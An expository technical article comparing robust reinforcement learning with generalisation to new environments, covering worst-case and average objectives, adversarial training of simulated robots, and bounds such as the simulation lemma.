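# Robust reinforcement learning and generalisation to new environments: how far they coincide when environments differ

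## Robustness and generalisation defined

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent usually learns in one setting and then works in another. For example, a walking robot trains in a simulator whose ground has a little more grip than real ground. A program that schedules cancer drugs trains on simulated patients and is then used for a patient whose tumour grows faster than any of theirs. Two lines of research deal with this mismatch. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning look for behaviour that still works when the environment responds to actions differently from what the designers assumed. Researchers in generalisation look for behaviour that works in environments that were not part of the agent's training. The two aims are similar, and a method built for one often achieves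 some of the other. But an agent can have either property without the other, and an agent with both can still do damage. How far the two coincide depends on what exactly one maximises, and over which environments.

### One environment, then many

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and the dynamics $P$, meaning the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle those probabilities and the past adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it has observed, which may be the whole history of the episode or only the current state. The return is the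 total reward the policy collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less, and its expected value is

$$J(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1 .$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The ordinary problem has one $P$, and the task is to find the policy with the highest $J$.

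Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe several environments at once with a contextual Markov decision process, a collection of environments indexed by a variable $c$, the context. The environments share only their actions. The context determines everything else: the dynamics, rewards, starting state and what the agent observes. It stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. In Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade games with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed of the level. In medicine it is the patient, since two patients can react differently to the same drug. The agent often cannot observe the context. $J(\pi;c)$ denotes the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the environment with context $c$.

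### The two objectives

The robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ J(\pi;P),$$

where $\mathcal P$, the uncertainty set, contains all the dynamics the designer wants protection against. Suppose someone has estimated the dynamics from a limited stock of data. Grand-Clément's example of an uncertainty set is then every $P$ whose probabilities lie within some $\epsilon$ of the estimates, with a smaller $\epsilon$ for transitions that turn up often in the data. The estimate itself is the nominal environment. One can picture a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an opponent, having seen it, picks the worst dynamics in the set. No real opponent need exist. What the designer gets from the exercise is a floor: whichever member of $\mathcal P$ turns out to be the true one, the expected return will not lie below the minimum. (Finding the best such policy is computationally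 hard when the set has an arbitrary shape.)

For generalisation one splits the contexts. The agent trains on a set $C_{\text{train}}$, training stops, and the score is the expected return on another set:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi;c)\big].$$

Generalisation is called zero-shot when the agent gets no further training in the test environments. In Procgen, the usual protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and test on the full range of levels. Many researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is the training score minus the test score. This number can mislead on its own. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (journal version, 2023), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier guessing at random on both sets of data has a gap of zero, and so does an agent that fails everywhere.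 They would use the gap only alongside the test score.

The robustness formula takes a minimum where the generalisation formula takes a mean, and the two settings also differ in what is known before testing. In robust training, the designer specifies the uncertainty set beforehand, and the guarantee covers every member of it, including dynamics the agent never experienced. In generalisation, the test contexts are unavailable until the test, and an agent can perform well on average while failing completely in a few of them.

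Kirk and colleagues class robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation in which the model of the environment is wrong and the designer optimises for the worst case. That seems right as a description of the situation, since the agent is trained in one environment and deployed in another. But the robust objective is not a special case of their formula, which takes an expectation over test contexts rather than the worst case. Researchers who prefer the expectation tend to choose it deliberately. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) defines generalisation as expected performance over the same kind of set that robust methods guard against, and calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes an environment hostile to the agent. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that policies trained for the worst case act so conservatively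 that their average performance suffers, and recommends making the context explicit in training instead.

### Three policies on three surfaces

A hypothetical delivery robot shows how much the choice matters. The robot may have to drive on dry tarmac (A), wet tarmac (B) or ice (C), using one of three policies. A policy's regret in an environment is the best return attainable there minus the policy's own return. If no other policies are available, the best attainable returns are 10 in A, 9 in B and 3 in C.

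| Policy | A | B | C | Mean | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.33 | 0 | 3 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 6 |
| Middle | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5.67 | 2 | 2 |

By the mean the fast policy wins, and by the worst case the cautious one. Minimax regret, which asks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, favours the middle one:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';c)-J(\pi;c)\Big].$$

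Regret is used because it does not penalise a policy for a low return on ice when no policy does well there. The cautious policy protects the robot in C, where there is little to gain anyway, but gives up 6 points in A. However, the minimax-regret choice depends on the best attainable returns as well as on the policies being seriously compared. Suppose a fourth policy, an ice specialist, gets 0, 0 and 9. Nobody would deploy it, since its largest regret is 10, but it raises the best attainable return in C to 9. The middle policy's largest regret then rises to 7, and the cautious policy, still at 6, becomes the minimax-regret choice.

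The mean also depends on how probable each environment is, which can't be determined from the returns. The fast policy's mean is 6.33 when the environments are weighted equally, but it rises above 9 if ice occurs one day in a hundred. The worst-case ranking is the same in both cases.

Two further objectives lie between the mean and the minimum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of cases. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent form that makes the family resemblance plain. Here it is for environments with probabilities $p(c)$:

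$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\lambda}(\pi)=\min_{q}\ \sum_{c}q(c)\,J(\pi;c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c q(c)=1,\ \ 0\le q(c)\le \frac{p(c)}{\lambda}.$$

CVaR can be described using an imaginary opponent who may make bad environments more likely, but by no more than a factor of $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the opponent cannot change the probabilities, so CVaR is the mean. With three equally likely surfaces, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst one when $\lambda$ is $1/3$ or below. At $\lambda=1/2$ the worst surface gets weight two thirds and the next worst one third, so CVaR is 3 for the fast policy, 3.33 for the cautious one and 3.67 for the middle one. The middle policy comes first here too, as it does for every $\lambda$ between 4/9 and 2/3.

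The distributionally robust objective moves the uncertainty up a level, from environments to probability distributions over environments:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi;P)\big].$$

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* that this version produces less conservative policies, because the designer can put prior knowledge about likely environments into $\mathcal M$. For the robot, let $\mathcal M$ contain every mixture of the uniform distribution, with weight $1-\rho$, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight $\rho$. A policy's score is then $(1-\rho)$ times its mean plus $\rho$ times its worst case. The fast policy scores highest when $\rho$ is below 1/4, the middle policy when $\rho$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and the cautious policy when $\rho$ is above 2/3. The table does not determine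 $\rho$, and Xu and colleagues list the choice of a suitable set among the field's open problems.

The problem depends on when the dynamics are drawn from $\mu$. In the version Grand-Clément analyses, they are redrawn at every step and the agent does not see the result. The expected return then depends only on the average dynamics, so the problem reduces to an ordinary robust one. A patient or a maze, however, stays the same for a whole episode. The agent never faces the average of two mazes, and an agent with memory can gain by working out which maze it is in.

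Suppose the robot meets a fourth surface, D, such as loose gravel, which nobody thought to include in the set, and the cautious policy scores 1 there. The policy's floor of 3 applied only to A, B and C, so no theorem has failed. Adding D to the set may change which policy is chosen. If the middle policy scores 2 on gravel, it now has the best worst case, which was the only reason for choosing the cautious policy. The fast policy's mean of 6.33 is no guide to its score on gravel either.

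### Robust to what

Xu and colleagues distinguish perturbations of observations, actions, dynamics and rewards. With perturbed observations, the agent acts on some $\tilde s$ instead of the true state $s$, as it might with a dirty camera, but the environment still evolves from $s$. With perturbed actions, the policy outputs $a$ and the motors carry out $\tilde a$. With perturbed dynamics, the agent observes the state correctly and its commands are carried out, but the same action in the same state has different consequences. With perturbed rewards, the same events are scored differently. In their usage, an environment discrepancy is a difference in dynamics or rewards, so a dirty camera does not count as one. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust methods, combines all four in a single loop, with one module that distorts observations, another that distorts actions, and an environment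 whose dynamics and rewards may also shift.

A method that is robust to one of these is not necessarily robust to the others. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms through 220 perturbation settings. The robust ones scored higher on average at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalised scale at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest. Among methods that learn by interacting with an environment, the best one depended on the source of the perturbation. One trained on randomly varied physics led under changed dynamics and delayed actions. Another, trained against an opponent that falsifies its observations, led under perturbed observations and also under perturbed actions, which it was not designed for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method is meant to address does not reliably predict where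 it is strong. Calling a method "robust" is therefore fairly uninformative without naming the perturbation, and a test on one kind of perturbation is weak evidence about another.

### Same distribution, shifted distribution, moving distribution

Xu and colleagues also sort tests of generalisation by how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. In the mildest case, both come from the same distribution. This still tests generalisation, because the agent trains on only a sample of contexts and may not have trained in the exact environment it is tested in. This case also has the cleanest theory. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, prove that the policy with the best average over $N$ sampled contexts falls short of the best possible average over the whole population by an amount that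 shrinks as $N$ grows. If the expected return changes smoothly with the context, and the context consists of four numbers, their bound shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes roughly sixteen times as many contexts.

In the second case, the test distribution differs from the training distribution. The standard example is moving from a simulator to a real robot. Another is a new combination of familiar values, as when an agent that has driven with a light load on tarmac, a heavy load on tarmac and a light load on ice now has to take a heavy load over ice. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee here from the contextual model alone, because one can always construct test contexts about which the training contexts give no information. A guarantee needs a further assumption that links the training and test contexts,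 such as an uncertainty set.

In the third case, the distribution keeps changing after deployment, so the agent faces a sequence of test distributions. For example, a tumour may develop a new kind of drug resistance during treatment.

Xie and colleagues use this division to separate the two fields. They define generalisation as performing well on new contexts from the population, and robustness as staying reliable when the context falls outside it. Xu and colleagues, like Kirk and colleagues, also count shifted distributions as generalisation. Contexts outside the population can therefore fall under either term, and one would expect the two aims to coincide there.

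Xie and colleagues' work on prostate cancer gives a practical example. Continuous treatment of advanced prostate cancer with the drug abiraterone kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition, so doctors have tried pausing it. The existing rule is to pause when PSA, a blood marker of the tumour's size, falls below half its starting value, and to resume when it returns to the starting value. In a simulator fitted to the records of 32 patients, the context is the initial number of cells of each type plus two parameters for competition and growth. The agent observes only the PSA relative to its starting value. Each month it decides whether to treat, and it earns one point per month, up to 65, until the tumour is a fifth larger than its original size.

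A policy trained for the average over simulated patients generalised to 1,000 new patients from the same distribution, keeping the disease from progressing for 50.35 months, compared with 29.58 under the existing rule. When Xie and colleagues let the competition and growth parameters vary from month to month, with an opponent choosing them in about a quarter of the months and chance in the rest, the same policy's result fell to 39.12 months. A policy trained against such an opponent reached 46.57 months, and on the unperturbed simulator it did only 1.58 months worse than the first policy. Errors of up to about 20% in the PSA reading, which affect observations but not dynamics, cut the first policy's result to 32.96 months, while a policy trained with such errors reached 44.49.

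The small loss of 1.58 months is evidence against the claim that worst-case training ruins average performance, at least for an uncertainty set like this one, which stays close to the fitted parameters. But it is less clear that training against the worst case produced the benefit. When the parameters varied at random, with no opponent, the robustly trained policies were still ahead by 7.3 to 7.7 months, about as much as with an opponent. Much of the benefit may come from training on varied dynamics, which generalisation researchers would have recommended anyway.

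### The claim and the reasons for it

Xu and colleagues survey robustness, safety and generalisation together. They close by claiming that robust and generalisable reinforcement learning "are found to be closely related" in settings where environments differ. They say that links between safety and either of the two have been observed but not thoroughly established. Their reasons are informal, and they present them as hypotheses.

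One is that a policy robust to noisy observations can be seen as generalising to states near those it trained on. This is plausible, but the claim is about dynamics and rewards, not observations. Another is that a policy that generalises to unseen scenarios can be regarded as robust to uncertain dynamics. This bears directly on the claim, but it holds only if the unseen scenarios cover the uncertainty set and the policy does tolerably in each of them. The fast policy fails the second condition, since it has the best mean in the table but scores nothing on ice. When the survey discusses certificates, which are proofs that a policy's performance will not drop below some level, it treats robustness as a matter of the worst-case shift and generalisation as a matter of natural shifts in distribution, and leaves the connection between them for future work. It also lists RARL, in which an opponent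 pushes a simulated robot about during training, under both robust methods and methods for generalisation. This is some evidence for the claim, but it shows only that one technique serves both aims, not that the aims coincide.

They also expect that training for robustness may smooth a policy so much that it performs worse on the original task, and that a network of limited size may do less well in any single environment if it has to handle many.

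The survey argues that robustness and generalisation are necessary for safety, because nobody should call an agent safe if it fails in new environments or under attack. It cites earlier work in which a policy that was safe without noise became unsafe once an attacker perturbed its observations. Even if both are necessary, they are not sufficient, because $J$ counts only reward. A policy can collect high reward in every environment of the set, and in new ones, while exceeding its cost budget, the limit on accumulated harm that a safe policy must respect whatever its reward.

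## Training against an opponent that pushes the robot

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the opponent learns to push the simulated robot more effectively while the agent learns to walk or balance. The pushes are meant to prepare the agent for a heavier body or a slipperier floor, though neither the body nor the floor changes during training. If this works, the agent has learned to handle new environments by becoming robust in a single one, which is a very direct argument for a link between robustness and generalisation.

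### A wrong model as an extra force

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), draws on H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs for the worst disturbance rather than the average one. Engineers in that tradition treat an error in the model as another disturbance. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as it would in the simulator if an extra force were dragging on its feet. Nobody can list every way in which a simulator might be wrong, and Pinto and colleagues hoped to avoid having to. They hypothesised that a policy able to cope with all disturbances would also cope with changed mass and friction. Morimoto and Doya had trained against an external opponent on the same principle in 2005, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts,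 and RARL extended the method to deep neural networks.

At each step both players observe the state $s_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ with its policy $\pi$, the opponent chooses a force $d_t$ with its own policy $\nu$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the opponent receives $-r_t$, so one player's gain is the other's loss:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\Big],\qquad |d_t|\le D .$$

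Solving such a game exactly takes far too much computation for a robot with continuous movements, so RARL trains the agent and the opponent in turn. It trains the agent for some rounds against a frozen opponent, then trains the opponent against the frozen agent, and repeats. The opponent has to keep learning because the agent would otherwise learn to handle only one fixed opponent. The bound $D$ works roughly like the fraction $\lambda$ in CVaR, because a stronger opponent makes training focus more on the agent's worst episodes. With $D=0$ the method reduces to ordinary training.

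The opponents learned pushes that make physical sense. When a cart stood still with its pole already tilting, the opponent pushed the pole further over. With a one-legged hopper, the opponent pushed against the direction of travel while the hopper was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, it pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction, roughly imitating a slippery floor.

### The 2017 results

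Pinto and colleagues used five simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a swimmer, the hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah" with a torso and two legs. The opponent could push the middle of the pole or swimmer, the feet of the hopper and walker, and the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies from different random starting points. The baseline was TRPO with no opponent. TRPO is a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and RARL used it to train both players.

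Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass of the pole or torso, and the friction, and ran the finished policies without further training. They left out the swimmer because neither matters much for it. TRPO's returns dropped sharply when friction differed from its training value, while RARL's held up better. RARL also generalised better to changed masses. When both quantities changed together, RARL scored higher for most combinations on the hopper and half-cheetah. These results were plotted but not tabulated, so the size of the gain is hard to estimate. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports that later methods of this family also perform better under changed friction or mass, as a side benefit.

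In the unchanged environment, the best RARL policy scored 5,854 on the walker, against 5,418 for the best TRPO policy, and 5,444 against 5,093 on the half-cheetah. On the hopper and swimmer, TRPO was ahead by about 1%. Robust training therefore did not ruin performance in the unchanged environment, but RARL's higher scores there complicate the comparison. No policy can beat the optimum for that environment, so TRPO had evidently not found it on the walker or half-cheetah, and some of RARL's lead on changed bodies may be the lead it started with. The hopper gives cleaner evidence because the two best policies began almost level, although RARL had the higher average over all 50 runs there too.

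### What a bounded force can imitate

A cart on a frictionless track shows when the premise holds exactly. A motor force $u$ gives a cart of mass $m$ the acceleration $u/m$. If the real cart has mass $m'$, the simulated one will move identically provided that an extra force $d$ satisfies $(u+d)/m=u/m'$, or

$$d=\Big(\frac{m}{m'}-1\Big)u .$$

If the opponent's greatest force is a fraction $k<1$ of the motor's, the opponent can imitate every mass from $m/(1+k)$ to $m/(1-k)$. With $k=1/4$, the range runs from 20% lighter to 33% heavier. A policy that scores at least $R$ against every force up to this limit also scores at least $R$ with every mass in the range, as long as the reward depends only on the motion and the motor command. Within that range, robustness to forces logically implies generalisation to masses. Sliding friction works similarly, because changing its coefficient by $\Delta\mu$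 is equivalent to adding a force of $\Delta\mu$ times the load on the foot, along the line of motion.

The argument fails when imitating a change would take more force than the opponent can apply, or a force somewhere it cannot push. It also fails for changes that depend on the past. If the motors respond one step late, the imitating force is $u_{t-1}-u_t$. This can be twice the motor's maximum, and it depends on the previous command, which an opponent that observes only the current state may not know. A changed reward also counts as an environment discrepancy, but no force can imitate it.

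In one respect the 2017 results are better than this argument predicts. On the hopper and walker, the opponent pushed only the feet, but the tests changed the mass of the torso. The hopper has six degrees of freedom and a push on its foot has only two components, so in general no such push can exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. RARL still generalised better. One plausible reason is that constant pushes give the agent practice at recovering from odd postures, which helps whatever caused them. Random pushes might have worked as well, but Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with training without pushes. The same doubt applies to the prostate cancer policies, which kept their lead when the tumour's parameters varied at random.

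The opponent's set also includes disturbances that a fixed change in mass could not produce. A robot's mass stays the same for a whole episode, whereas the opponent can push forwards at one step and backwards at the next. The agent therefore trains for a robot whose mass changes from step to step, which will never exist, and this may lower its return.

### Overfitting to one opponent

The guarantee for the cart holds only if the agent can cope with every force within the bound, but training pits it against one opponent at a time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains the danger with a robot that walks east while the opponent supplies wind from the north or the south. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot scores 10 if it leans into the wind, 0 if it leans the wrong way, and 6 if it walks upright with short, careful steps.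 The careful walk has the best worst case, but training the agent and opponent in turn may not find it. If the opponent blows from the north, the agent does best to lean north. The opponent then switches to the south, the agent follows, and this can repeat indefinitely. Whenever training stops, the agent is leaning one way and would score 0 if the wind came from the other side.

Adding random noise to the opponent's force at each step doesn't fix this, because gusts from both sides cancel out over an episode. The agent needs to face steady north winds in some episodes and steady south winds in others. Leaning then scores 5 on average while careful walking still scores 6, so the agent learns to walk carefully. In game theory terms, the game may have no equilibrium between single fixed strategies, and the opponent has to randomise over whole strategies.

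Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether agents were robust only to the opponent they trained with by swapping opponents between training runs. Agents trained against one opponent did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, which were no stronger in principle. A high reward at the end of training therefore did not show that an agent was robust. Agents trained against three opponents did about equally well against their own and other runs' opponents. A fairer test than the final training score is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it, which Pinto and colleagues also did. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) combines that test with a separate sweep of mass, friction and damping without an opponent, so it scores robustness to forces and generalisation to new physics separately.

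The remedy in the 2020 experiment was to train the agent against a population of opponents, each started from different random weights. The program picked one opponent at random for each episode and updated each opponent only on the episodes it played. If the agent becomes too specialised against one opponent, another can exploit the weakness. The opponents acted through the motors instead of pushing the body directly, adding up to 0.25 to commands that the agent could set between −1 and 1. This corresponds to $k=1/4$ in the cart example, but a hopper is more complicated than the cart because its motors cannot change the path of its centre of mass while it is in the air, so neither can an opponent that works through them. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore think their opponents cannot represent large changes in mass and friction.

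They trained on the hopper, the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", with ten runs each. There were eight held-out tests per body, each with a different mixture of high-friction and low-friction parts. On the hopper these had 1.3 and 0.7 times the normal friction, and on the other two bodies 0.9 and 0.1 times. The average returns were:

| Body | No opponent | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
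| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

A population of opponents helped a great deal on the hopper and modestly on the half-cheetah, but on the ant it added almost nothing to the gain from a single opponent. Training against a single opponent was unreliable. It nearly doubled the hopper's return on these tests, but on a separate grid of masses and friction values the hopper did 7% worse than with no opponent. This conflicts with the 2017 results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the difference arose because Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the points where force was applied.

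The hopper's scores also varied widely between tests. When trained with three opponents, it scored 2,080 or more on five of the tests but about 600 on the other three, barely above the 550 to 560 scored by agents trained with no opponent. Domain randomisation, which trained directly on varied mass and friction, had nearly the same average (1,636) but never scored below 1,560. So although training against opponents is designed for the worst case, its worst scores on the hopper were far below those of domain randomisation, which is designed for the average. This is consistent with the opponents' forces being able to imitate some of the friction changes but not others, though the experiment does not establish that as the cause.

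With the total number of training steps fixed, the hopper's results improved as the number of opponents rose to three, then tended to decline as it rose further, up to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that each opponent in a large population gets too little training, but they did not test this separately, and they say they have no compelling theory of why training against a population works.

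### When the opponent is too strong

In the cart example, an opponent as strong as the motor ($k=1$) can imitate any mass from half the nominal one up to infinity. No policy can move an infinitely heavy cart, so every policy has the same poor worst case and the robust objective gives good and useless policies the same score. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent the agent from succeeding. Even a weaker opponent may make the agent so cautious that it does poorly in an ordinary environment.

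Besides the bound $D$, another problem is that the two players may learn at different speeds. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how RARL's opponent can improve faster than the agent, which then faces overly aggressive pushes before it has learned the task. The paper's remedy is to score the opponent by the agent's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. A violent push that adds little cost then lowers the opponent's score. This is close to the original H-infinity idea, in which the designer limits how much harm a disturbance can do per unit of its size.

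The loss can be severe. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) ran M2TD3, which trains for the worst physical parameters in a given range. On the unmodified hopper it scored 362, against 2,999 for PPO, a standard algorithm with no robust component, and its policy was still poor after training on twice as much data. Either excessive caution or a failure to learn could explain the low score, and the score is not enough to tell which.

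### Pessimism without a push

Recent methods still prepare the robot for the worst case, but without pushing it during training. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue that a learned opponent explores only some of the possible disturbances, which leaves blind spots, and that relying on extreme cases causes instability and excessive caution. Their method, RAPO, trains the robot in the nominal simulator and applies pessimism when estimating the value of each action.

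RAPO keeps an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. It gives simulator $k$ a weight proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is its initial weight and $h_k$ the value that the agent can expect there after one step. Simulators in which the agent does badly therefore count for more. RAPO then draws possible next states from the weighted ensemble and, instead of averaging their values $V$, computes

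$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

On the left side of the formula, an imaginary opponent shifts the probabilities from $\hat p$ to $p$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The right side replaces the search over all distributions with a search for one number, $\eta$, which a small neural network predicts for each state and action. For example, if two equally likely next states are worth 10 and 8, a budget of 0.11 lets the opponent raise the probability of the worse state from 50% to about 73%. The formula then gives 8.54, compared with the original mean of 9 and the minimum of 8.

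In Kim and Sreenath's hardest test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) carried a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The out-of-distribution test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random forces and torques drawn from a range twice as large as in training.

| Method | Error, training range (cm) | Error, outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
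|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The errors cover only flights that did not crash, so they make PPO look better than it was. RARL's pushes helped outside the training range but increased the error inside it by 12%. However, the test increased the disturbing forces along with the load and cable, so it doesn't isolate generalisation to new dynamics. RAPO's error inside the range barely increased. Its crash rate of zero is uncertain because Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 episodes, and no crashes in 20 flights is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

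On the walker, RAPO's returns stayed close to PPO's while mass, inertia, friction and motor strength were within 20% of nominal. When one of them was 50% off, RAPO kept high returns, while PPO collapsed and RARL was unstable. But this only weakly supports the idea that forces can stand in for modelling errors, because RAPO's ensemble contains the modelling errors themselves. Someone has to choose which parameters to vary, and Pinto and colleagues wanted to avoid having to list them.

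The main drawback in the nominal environment is extra computing time, since every update uses the whole ensemble. Kim and Sreenath also prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's worst-case value is at most $\gamma\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$ below its nominal value, so the best robust policy loses no more than that in the nominal environment. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 9,900 times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ and the largest possible return is 100, so the theorem is informative only for budgets $\epsilon$ below about 0.00005. The measured results are much better evidence that the loss is small.

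Foffano and colleagues' own method, AD-RRL, needs no list of parameters. It trains a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in many small steps, on episodes from the nominal environment. The model generates ten-step trajectories for the agent to train on. At each denoising step, AD-RRL shifts the generated states in the direction that lowers the predicted return. It limits these shifts so that, over all the steps together, no trajectory becomes more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely as before, the same limit that CVaR places on its imaginary opponent.

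When Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most settings. In the nominal environment, it scored 4,358 on the walker, while PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it extends with adversarial guidance, scored 3,489. On the hopper, AD-RRL scored 2% lower than PolyGRAD in the nominal environment (3,280 against 3,347) but did better once the physics changed. Training AD-RRL took 3 days and 20 hours on a cluster node with a data-centre GPU, while training PPO took about half an hour on a laptop.

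AD-RRL's returns also fell when the changes were extreme, such as a much heavier cart under the pole. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the model generates only trajectories that are plausible under the training physics. The CVaR limit makes this likely, since a trajectory with zero probability still has zero probability after multiplying by $1/\lambda$. A push, by contrast, can put the robot into motions that the nominal physics would never produce alone. Training on the changed parameters is another way to get such motions. M2TD3, which trains this way, overtook AD-RRL on the walker under changed physics when given twice as much data, although the two performed equally well in the nominal environment.

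## How performance guarantees carry over to changed dynamics

A bounded force could exactly reproduce the effect of changing the cart's mass, but most changes to an environment have no exact substitute. A cruder argument still covers many of them. If the new dynamics are close to dynamics in which a policy does well, its return can fall only by a limited amount, which can be calculated. This result is called the simulation lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration.

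### What a small change can cost

"Close" refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If an action takes a robot to its goal 95% of the time under $P$ and 94% under $P'$, and into a ditch otherwise, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the distance between $P$ and $P'$ is at most $e$ for every state and action, every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be its expected returns from state $s$ under $P$ and $P'$. The immediate reward is the same under both, so any difference comes from what happens next:

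$$V(s)-V'(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P'(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')+\sum_{s'}P'(s'|s,a)\big(V(s')-V'(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the dynamics for one step and then going back to the old ones. Returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability of $e$ from the best next state to the worst costs at most $eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of the differences that remain after that step. None of them exceeds $\Delta$, the largest gap between $V$ and $V'$ in any state. Therefore

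$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,e\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,e\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because one wrong step can lose the whole remaining return, and there are in effect $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which this can happen. If the rewards also differ, by up to $\epsilon_R$, that adds only $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, because a changed reward doesn't put the robot in a different state.

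With $R_{\max}=1$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is 0.9 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible return is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 99 and the largest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Kim and Sreenath's bound for RAPO has the same form, with $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ in place of $e$.

Some of this pessimism comes from the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, the recursion charges for misplacing a probability of $e$ again at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They track instead how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$. This gives

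$$\Delta\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

or 0.83 in the first example and 49.7 in the second. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because a simple example attains it. Under $P$, a robot stays on a ledge for ever and earns 1 per step. Under $P'$, it has a 1% chance per step of falling into a pit, where it earns nothing and from which it cannot escape. At $\gamma=0.99$ its expected return drops from 100 to about 50.

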